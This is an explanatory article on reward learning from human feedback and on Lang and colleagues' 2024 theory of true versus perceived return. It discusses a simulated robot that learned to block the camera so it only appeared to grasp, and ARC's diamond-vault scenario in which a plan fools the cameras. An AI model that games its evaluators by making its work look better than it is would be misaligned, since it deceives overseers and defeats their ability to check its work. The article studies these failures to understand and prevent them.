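# True return and human-perceived return in reward learning from human feedback

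## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula but a person can pick the better of two attempts, as with writing a helpful answer or a good summary. ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude were all trained with some version of it.

The method rewards a system for how good its behaviour seems to the person judging it, the *evaluator*. This is usually a fair guide to how good the behaviour is, but evaluators can miss or misread things, so the behaviour they rate highest may not be the best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of this gap. It distinguishes the *true return* of a course of events, which is its worth by the evaluator's own values given what really happened, from its *perceived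 return*, which is the worth the evaluator expects given what they saw. The theory builds on an older result that a learning system can find the best behaviour using only the judgements of an evaluator who sees everything and judges it correctly.

### States, rewards and policies

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent is setting up software on a user's computer. It installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, and then it can either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running calculations on the card. The CUDA installation may fail.

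Each situation the computer can be in is a *state*, and each thing the agent can do there is an *action*. Each state has a *reward*, a number that measures how much the user values reaching it: 1 for working drivers, 10 for working CUDA, −5 for a failed installation that leaves an error message in the log, and 0 for the start and the finish. The sequence of four states in a run is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is its *return*.

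| Trajectory | Rewards in order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers, then stop | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Install the drivers, then CUDA successfully | 0, 1, 10, 0 | 11 |
| Install the drivers, then fail to install CUDA | 0, 1, −5, 0 | −4 |

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The same policy can lead to different trajectories, because whether the installation works depends on chance, so the value of a policy is its average return. If half of all attempts succeed, the policy "attempt CUDA" is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and "stop after the drivers" is worth 1. Attempting is better as long as the chance of success is above one in three.

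In symbols, write $\vec{s} = s_0, \dots, s_T$ for a trajectory and $R(s)$ for the reward of a state. The return is

$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (In the installation case $\gamma = 1$, so nothing is discounted.) If $P^\pi(\vec{s})$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ brings about the trajectory $\vec{s}$, the value of the policy is

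$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^\pi(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies $R$, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest $J$.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF is for cases where nobody can supply $R$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Its system runs three processes in parallel.

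1. The policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that a second network, the *reward model*, predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from these trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, or calls the two equal, or says that they cannot compare them, in which case the pair drops out.
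3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices collected so far.

The reward model saves human time. A policy of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can grade by hand. With a reward model supplying the rewards, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and averaged three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per experiment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behavior for which a reward formula would be hard to write by hand.

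When the policy is a language model, the evaluator compares two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the usual training objective as the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

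### The choice formula

To fit a reward model to choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is that people tend to choose the trajectory with the higher return, and that they choose it more reliably the larger the difference:

$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}\,'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the evaluator prefers $\vec{s}$ to $\vec{s}\,'$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The positive number $\beta$ measures how consistent the evaluator is. When $\beta$ is near zero, they choose almost at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the option with the higher return. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and in the RLHF literature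 an evaluator who follows it is *Boltzmann-rational*. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the odds of one player beating the other.

Suppose $\beta = 0.2$ in the installation case. A successful installation has a return 10 higher than stopping, so the evaluator prefers it with probability $\sigma(0.2 \times 10) = \sigma(2)$, about 88.1%. Stopping has a return 5 higher than a failed installation, so the evaluator prefers stopping with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73.1%. Success and failure differ by 15, so the evaluator prefers success with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 95.3%, and picks the failed installation about one time in twenty. Under this model, that choice is a random error. It is as if the evaluator adds random noise to their estimate of each trajectory and then chooses the higher result. If the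 noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the sigmoid.

The reward model learns by making the observed choices as probable as it can. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the cross-entropy

$$-\sum \big[\mu_1 \log \hat{P}(\vec{s}_1 \succ \vec{s}_2) + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}(\vec{s}_2 \succ \vec{s}_1)\big],$$

where the sum runs over the compared pairs, $\hat{P}$ is the model's predicted probability, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the choice: 1 and 0 if the evaluator took the first trajectory, one half each for a tie. Suppose the model starts by scoring success and stopping equally. It predicts 50%, and each choice of success costs it a loss of 0.69. If it raises the score of success by 2, the prediction becomes 88.1% and the loss on such a choice falls to 0.13. Raising the score further would reduce that loss again, but it would cost more on the 11.9% of occasions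 when the evaluator chooses the other way. Over many comparisons the two effects balance exactly where the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. When the choices really do follow the formula, fitting by maximum likelihood in this way recovers the true parameters, a result for which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of statistical work.

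Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the comparison. Under the unmodified formula, the error rate approaches zero as the difference in return grows.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that a learning system with unlimited comparisons could find out everything about $G$ except one additive constant.

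With unlimited data, the frequency with which evaluators choose one trajectory over another settles on the exact probability $P$. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, so one can run it backwards and read off the difference in return:

$$G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}\,') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,')}{1 - P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,')}.$$

Any trajectory can serve as a reference. Comparing all the others with it gives their returns relative to the reference's return, which remains unknown. In the installation case, let $c$ be the return of stopping, the reference. If success is preferred to stopping 88.1% of the time, success has return $c + 10$. If failure is preferred to stopping 26.9% of the time, failure has return $c - 5$.

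The missing constant does no harm. The probabilities $P^\pi(\vec{s})$ add up to one, so adding $c$ to every return adds $c$ to the value of every policy and leaves their order alone. With even odds of success, attempting CUDA is worth $c + 2.5$ and stopping is worth $c$. Attempting wins whatever $c$ may be, and by the same 2.5 as before. Nor does the system need to know $\beta$ in order to rank policies. If it assumes $\beta = 1$ when the truth is 0.2, all the differences come out at a fifth of their real size, and the best policy is still the best. (With a KL penalty in the objective the scale does matter, because it sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. The constant still drops out.)

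This method relies on the evaluator's mistakes, because their frequency shows how far apart two returns are. An evaluator who never made mistakes would always rank success above stopping and stopping above failure. Returns of 11, 1 and −4 fit those choices, but so do returns of 2, 1 and −100. An attempt at CUDA with a 50% chance of success is worth 3.5 under the first set, so the agent should try, but −49 under the second, so it should stop. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of the returns, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring these distances from mistakes depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and that many other kinds of noise would not carry the same information.

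Different *rewards* can also produce the same return. For example, adding 3 to the reward for reaching the state with working drivers and subtracting 3 from whatever step comes next would leave every total and every choice the same. This is a simple instance of *potential shaping*. The best policy stays the same because policies depend on totals.

For language models, evaluators compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. These constants do not affect the choice of a response either, since the model does not choose the prompt, but they mean that scores from unrelated prompts are not on a common scale. More generally, *ResponseRank* (2025) states that scores are comparable only between items connected by a chain of similar comparisons.

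### What the proof assumes about the evaluator

The choice formula uses $G(\vec{s})$, the true return of what actually happened. To choose with those probabilities, a person must see the whole trajectory and judge it correctly by their own values. They can make random mistakes, provided these become rarer as the difference in return grows, but not systematic ones. Lang and colleagues point out that earlier theory of RLHF assumed full observation, and Skalse and colleagues list among their limitations that real data are unlikely to follow the assumed process perfectly.

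The fitting procedure cannot detect systematic mistakes in human comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73.1% of the time. Solving the formula for the difference in return, with $\beta = 0.2$, gives the wrong answer a return 5 higher than the right one. A million more comparisons with the same split would give the same result. The same problem arises when evaluators misread what a simulated robot hand is doing on a screen, as some did in 2017.

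Studying the choices more closely may not correct such mistakes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models evaluators who can attend more closely to some pairs than to others and who give a default answer when they are not attending. If nothing more is known about the attention or the defaults, then for *any* candidate set of rewards there are defaults that explain the observed choices equally well. Neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model helps. Recovering the evaluator's considered values requires information besides the choices, such as what the evaluator saw or believed.

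Perceived return differs from true return when the evaluator's judgements are wrong about the world, and a reward model that reproduces those judgements perfectly will reproduce the mistake. Fitting the judgements poorly is a separate error, which can occur even when every judgement is right.

In practice the two errors are easy to confuse, because both can produce a policy whose score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this pattern over-optimisation and lists several possible sources, including a reward model that cannot represent the preferences and one that has overfitted its sample of them. He writes that identifying which of these causes a given failure is an open research question. Showing the trained policy's behaviour to the evaluators would at least narrow down the cause. If they dislike it, the reward model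 has misrepresented their preferences, but if they approve of bad behaviour, a better reward model would not have helped.

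## Early signs that evaluators reward appearances, 2017 to 2023

### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), a blog post that accompanied the research of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp an object. Evaluators compared video clips of its attempts, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Fitting the evaluators' comparisons more carefully could not have prevented this.

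On a flat screen, a hand that holds an object and a hand that hovers in front of it can look the same. Evaluators who want the object grasped will then rate both clips equally, although only the grasp has a high true return. Training on these ratings gives the real grasp no advantage, and hovering is presumably easier to find by trial and error.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This remedy depended on somebody noticing the hovering and knowing what the picture lacked, and OpenAI presents it as a fix for this particular problem only. The post warns more generally that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours look correct.

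Christiano and colleagues report a failure in the video game Pong that looks similar but has a different cause. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. A program generated the comparisons in that test from the game's real score, so they contained no errors. The reward model's predictions were wrong for a style of play that was probably rare in its early data, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback should continue throughout training. Continued feedback would not have stopped the robot from hovering, because evaluators would have judged each new clip favourably too.

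When evaluators see too little, their feedback may fail to teach the agent instead of rewarding behaviour that only looks good. In the game Q\*bert, an agent trained on real human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were too confusing to judge. The robot hand is more worrying because training found a specific behaviour that looked good because of the evaluators' limited view.

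### Values and errors behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty of correcting such mistakes from choices alone arises for any behaviour and any kind of error, not just for inattentive evaluators. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, so a pair $(p, R)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Even a system that knows what the person would do in every situation knows only $\pi$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

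For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner $p$ produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because $p$ can produce $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Observing the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions, but each makes calling a sensible choice because it pairs the reward function with a different belief about Bob's cards. The same ambiguity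 arises when an evaluator picks the clip of the hovering hand. They may value grasping and misjudge the depth, or they may see the gap and like hovering.

A system that knows nothing about the reward function can also do very badly. The *regret* of a policy is the value lost by using it instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which states that for every policy $\pi$,

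$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. Suppose one button is worth 1 and another is worth −1, and the system cannot tell which is which. Pressing the wrong button has a regret of 2. Pressing one at random is worth 0 on average, which is a regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret.

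Scientists often get around this kind of impossibility by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most of the paper is about why that fails here. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair $(p, R)$ of planner and reward function that explains a policy yields the policy in one more step, applying $p$ to $R$, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into absurd explanations that are almost as short. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way. Another is that the person's only wish, at every moment, is to do exactly what they are doing. Simplicity also fails to determine the sign of the person's values. If $(p, R)$ fits, reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given,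 produces the same behaviour with a program that is hardly any longer.

These results assume a programming language in which the operations involved are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and support with examples, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. An irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, can shift what people are willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to quantify every such bias.

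People nevertheless work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share *normative assumptions* about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The choice formula is one such assumption, since it treats every departure from the evaluator's values as random. The researchers who drew white lines made a better one when they assumed that the evaluators wanted the object grasped and that the flat picture was misleading them. The theorem does not establish how few assumptions would be enough, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number will do when combined with plenty of data.

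### Attributes left out of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case of a system that optimises a *proxy*, a stand-in goal that covers only some of the things a person values. Its example is a website's recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers' utility is the sum of the four. To represent limits on users' attention and screen space, the example requires the squares of the four values to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

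Suppose that the site starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the system raises the proxy, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

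At first, moving resources into revenue and engagement raises the proxy and also lifts utility from 16 to 20, the highest total possible. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, and the change that produces the last gain of 0.14 in the proxy lowers utility by 1.86. Designers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

The general model has any number of attributes. Both the utility $U$ and a cost function $C$ increase with every attribute, and a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes and omits at least one. If optimisation converges to a state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute to reduce $C$ and then raise one that the proxy includes.

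That is not necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large under two conditions.

1. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are possible and worth at least $u$ is *compact*. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than $u$.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on $u$ and on the proxy.

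The set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the system can still raise the score by reducing the omitted attribute to increase one that the proxy includes. The highest scores therefore lie outside the set, and a system that keeps improving its score must eventually leave it. If the first condition fails, there is some proxy, and some way of optimising it, for which utility keeps returning to $u$ or above.

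A case with two attributes shows what the first condition rules out. Let $x$ and $y$ be changes from the starting levels, with a fixed budget $x + y \le 0$, and let the proxy be $x$ alone. If utility is $x + y$, the system can move resources from $y$ to $x$ indefinitely and utility stays at 0, because each unit gained offsets the unit lost. Now let utility be $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, so that each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. Utility starts at −2. Moving 3 units brings it to about −20, and moving 10 brings it to about −22,000. Diminishing returns are common in what people value, which makes the theorem hard to dismiss. But the theorem describes optimisation without limit, and in the table above a system that stopped halfway would have benefited its designers.

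Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first applies if the system can hold all the omitted attributes constant, in which case every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In the second, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and rewrites the proxy around whatever matters most at that point. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others at the margin, and the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is revised. However, the model assumes that the person sees the true state each time, and designers who cannot see that well-being has collapsed will not know to put it back into the proxy.

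Evaluators with a partial view also differ from a proxy that ignores an attribute, because they guess at what they cannot see. If the guess is always the same, it adds a constant to the perceived return, and the omitted-attributes model still applies. If the guess depends on what is on the screen, a policy can raise its perceived return by influencing the guess, as the robot did by lining up its hand with the object. Lang and colleagues point out that a proxy may omit attributes because it rests on the beliefs of someone who sees only part of the world, and the 2021 model does not represent those beliefs.

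### The diamond and the camera

In the white-lines episode, people supplied the missing information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers getting it from the AI system instead. The report centres on an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where many sensors and mechanical devices protect a diamond.

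An AI system operates the devices. Its core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure chooses the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture can score as well as a plan that stops the thief.

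More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think they are a sensible precaution. But they object that a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the cameras together, and that needing ever more sensors as protection from one's own security system is dangerous. They propose using the predictor itself. It has to take account of the tampering to predict what the camera will show afterwards, so the information that people lack is somewhere in its internal state. One could extract that information by training a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". People would train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer.

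However, two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
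|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond on pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond on pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so both have the same loss. Any mistake in the human answers gives the simulator a lower loss than the translator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistake. A reward based on the simulator's answers would reproduce the perceived return, including its errors, while one based on the translator's answers would account for the theft.

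In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for training methods that would produce the direct translator. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between worlds that look the same on camera, as the direct translator's would. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing, more or less at random, one of the worlds that fit the video. Another idea was to penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers across a series of gradually changing scenarios. If a thief put a false picture in front of the camera faster in each theft, until it went up between two frames, the direct translator's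 answers would hardly change from one theft to the next, while the simulator's would switch abruptly from "No" to "Yes". This approach fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" would barely change the network's internal state but would describe a very different world.

These counterexamples are hypothetical. ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal as soon as someone can describe a plausible way it could fail. A method rejected in the contest might still work on real networks, but nobody could rely on it without further reason to think it would.

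In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Lang and colleagues still called the problem unsolved in 2024. ARC has since turned to a more basic task, explaining step by step how a neural network produces its outputs. According to a copy of its homepage on Longterm Wiki, this is the most promising approach to the report's broader agenda. Someone who understood why a network's answers are accurate in training could predict when they would stop being accurate, as might happen if the network told the truth only when it appeared to be in training.

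In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announces his return as the centre's executive director and explains that the plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI overtakes its work. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Developers do not yet have a proven way to find out from the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

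### A gap without a definition

By 2023 researchers had seen a policy earn approval by looking right, and had good reasons to think that neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations would prevent other cases. But they had no formula for the reward that a system would learn from an evaluator with a partial view. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner includes false beliefs but does not separate them from every other source of error. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe how a person draws conclusions from a video, but do not derive the policy that training on that person's preferences would produce. Lang and colleagues note that a 2023 review of RLHF's limitations by Casper and colleagues discusses partial observability only briefly.

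Without such a formula, researchers could not say how far a policy's apparent value exceeded its real value, or whether the robot hand's behavior was an accident of one camera angle or something that training tends to produce. To answer these questions, they needed a definition of perceived return that includes the evaluator's beliefs, and a proof of which policies are optimal when a system learns from that return.

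## The 2024 theory of perceived return

Lang and colleagues change one assumption in the proof that unlimited comparisons reveal the true return. Their evaluator still has fixed values and follows the choice formula, but sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. From this they work out what RLHF learns, which policies it favours, and how those policies differ from the best one.

### What the evaluator sees and believes

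Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates the theory with housework. In an interview with Filan on the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, he imagined himself as a child whose parents ask him to clean the house when he would rather go out and play. He could sweep the dirt under the couch, or he could keep walking through the living room with his broom so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him working.

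A version of this case with invented numbers is enough to explain the whole theory. Suppose the cleaning can go four ways.

| What happens | What the parents see | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The child throws the dirt away | A clean floor | 10 |
| The child sweeps the dirt under the couch | A clean floor | −2 |
| The child runs out of time | A half-cleaned floor | 4 |
| The child carries the dirt past the parents and throws it away | The dirt going out, then a clean floor | 8.5 |

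The last outcome is worth 1.5 less than the first because it interrupts the television.

An *observation function* $O$ maps each state to what the evaluator sees, so a trajectory $\vec{s} = s_0, \dots, s_T$ produces a sequence of observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s}) = O(s_0), \dots, O(s_T)$. Observations are *deterministic*, meaning that a state always produces the same observation, but different states can also share an observation, as in the first two rows. Unlike the evaluator, the agent always sees the whole state.

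After seeing a sequence $\vec{o}$, the evaluator assigns each trajectory a probability $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ of being what really happened. The *belief matrix* $\mathbf{B}$ collects these probabilities, with one row for each thing the evaluator may see. Suppose that the parents, on seeing a clean floor, think it 75% likely that the dirt is gone:

| | Thrown away | Under the couch | Out of time | Carried past, thrown away |
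|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-cleaned floor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirt going out, then clean floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only requirement is that each row adds up to 1. The evaluator may have reached these beliefs by reasoning carefully about how the agent is likely to behave, or may be very naive.

The perceived return of a trajectory is the average of the true returns that the evaluator thinks possible, weighted by these beliefs:

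$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s})) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}\,').$$

A clean floor has a perceived return of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7, wherever the dirt went. The parents can identify the other two outcomes with certainty, so the perceived returns of those outcomes equal their true returns, 4 and 8.5. For an evaluator who could always tell what had happened, $G_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $G$ for every outcome, as in the older proof.

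The theory covers evaluators who lack information, not those who lack time or expertise. Emmons suggested to Filan that a lack of understanding may work in much the same way. For example, a chess program that searches more positions than its opponent in effect sees facts about the game that the opponent cannot. But he said the paper proves nothing precise about this. The theory also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover an agent that tells its evaluator that all is well.

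### Why RLHF maximises perceived value

The evaluator now chooses by perceived return:

$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}\,'))\big).$$

Ordinary RLHF takes no account of this. It looks for a return function $\tilde{G}$ that would produce the same choices, with the same frequencies, in an evaluator who saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, inverting the sigmoid as in the older proof gives

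$$\tilde{G}(\vec{s}) - \tilde{G}(\vec{s}\,') = G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}\,').$$

So $\tilde{G}(\vec{s}) = G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) + c$: the system learns the perceived return, up to the usual harmless constant.

With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the parents prefer a clean floor to a half-cleaned one with probability $\sigma(0.2 \times 3)$, about 64.6%. Inverting the formula from this probability gives a difference of 3. The real difference is 6 if the child threw the dirt away and −6 if it is under the couch, but the system learns 3 in both cases.

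Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average of the learned return, which is the perceived value

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^\pi(\vec{s})\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}).$$

This is the paper's Proposition 4.1: with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, the policies that RLHF treats as optimal are those that maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The derivation needs deterministic observations because otherwise the same trajectory could look different on different occasions. The frequency of a choice would then be an average over several sigmoids, and inverting that average would not give the average difference in perceived return. A reward model that adds up scores state by state may also be unable to represent $G_{\text{obs}}$, because $G_{\text{obs}}$ scores a whole trajectory and may not split into a sum of rewards for single states. Lang and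 colleagues set this problem aside for convenience and expect the basic picture to hold despite it. The problem does not arise for a language model whose reward model gives each response a single score.

In an online post about the paper, Lang and colleagues rewrite perceived value in a way that makes the trouble easier to see. Let $B^\pi(\vec{s})$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to $\vec{s}$ on average when the agent follows $\pi$. Reordering the sums gives

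$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B^\pi(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^\pi(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

The two formulas use the same returns and differ only in the probabilities. A policy does well on $J$ if high-return outcomes are likely, and on $J_{\text{obs}}$ if the evaluator thinks they probably happened. For example, a child who always sweeps the dirt under the couch never throws it away, but his parents think each time that he probably did.

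Other ways of choosing might not help the evaluator. Suppose the child can only clean honestly, sweep the dirt under the couch or stop halfway, and honest cleaning sometimes runs out of time, leaving the floor half-cleaned. If the parents prefer to see a clean floor, their feedback favours sweeping, because the floor then always looks clean. If they prefer to see a half-cleaned floor, it favours stopping halfway. However they choose between the two sights, their feedback never makes honest cleaning the single best policy. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure in the paper's appendix to argue that the problem doesn't come from their formula for human choice. They consider that formula optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

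### Overestimation and underestimation

An evaluator can rate a trajectory too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation and underestimation errors separately, so that neither is ever negative:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})).$$

The averages over what a policy $\pi$ brings about are $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$. They are related to the two values by an identity:

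$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi).$$

The proof starts with a single trajectory. If the evaluator rates it too high, then $E^+ = G_{\text{obs}} - G$ and $E^- = 0$. If they rate it too low, then $E^+ = 0$ and $E^- = G - G_{\text{obs}}$. If they are right, both are zero. In all three cases $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$, and averaging both sides over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces gives the identity.

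Suppose honest cleaning takes too long one time in five, whether or not the child shows his parents the dirt, and sweeping the dirt under the couch always works. The three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | True value $J$ | Perceived value $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $\overline{E}^+$ | $\overline{E}^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.8 | 6.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Sweep under the couch | −2 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
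| Clean and show the dirt | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning is the best policy, but it looks the worst to the parents, because they suspect that the dirt may be under the couch. RLHF would select the policy of cleaning and showing the dirt. If showing the dirt were impossible, RLHF would select the policy of sweeping it under the couch.

The identity involves only the difference between the two errors, so an evaluator can misjudge every run and still be right about a policy's value on average.

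When answers are simply right or wrong and the evaluator is sure of each verdict, a right answer can count as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average overestimation error is then the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and the average underestimation error is the share that are right but rejected. For example, if 50 of 100 answers are right and the evaluator approves 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, the true value is 0.5 and the perceived value is 0.6, with an overestimation error of 0.2 and an underestimation error of 0.1. Lang and colleagues draw the testable conclusion that if training raises approval without changing accuracy, the evaluator must be approving a larger share of the wrong answers, rejecting a smaller share of the right ones, or both.

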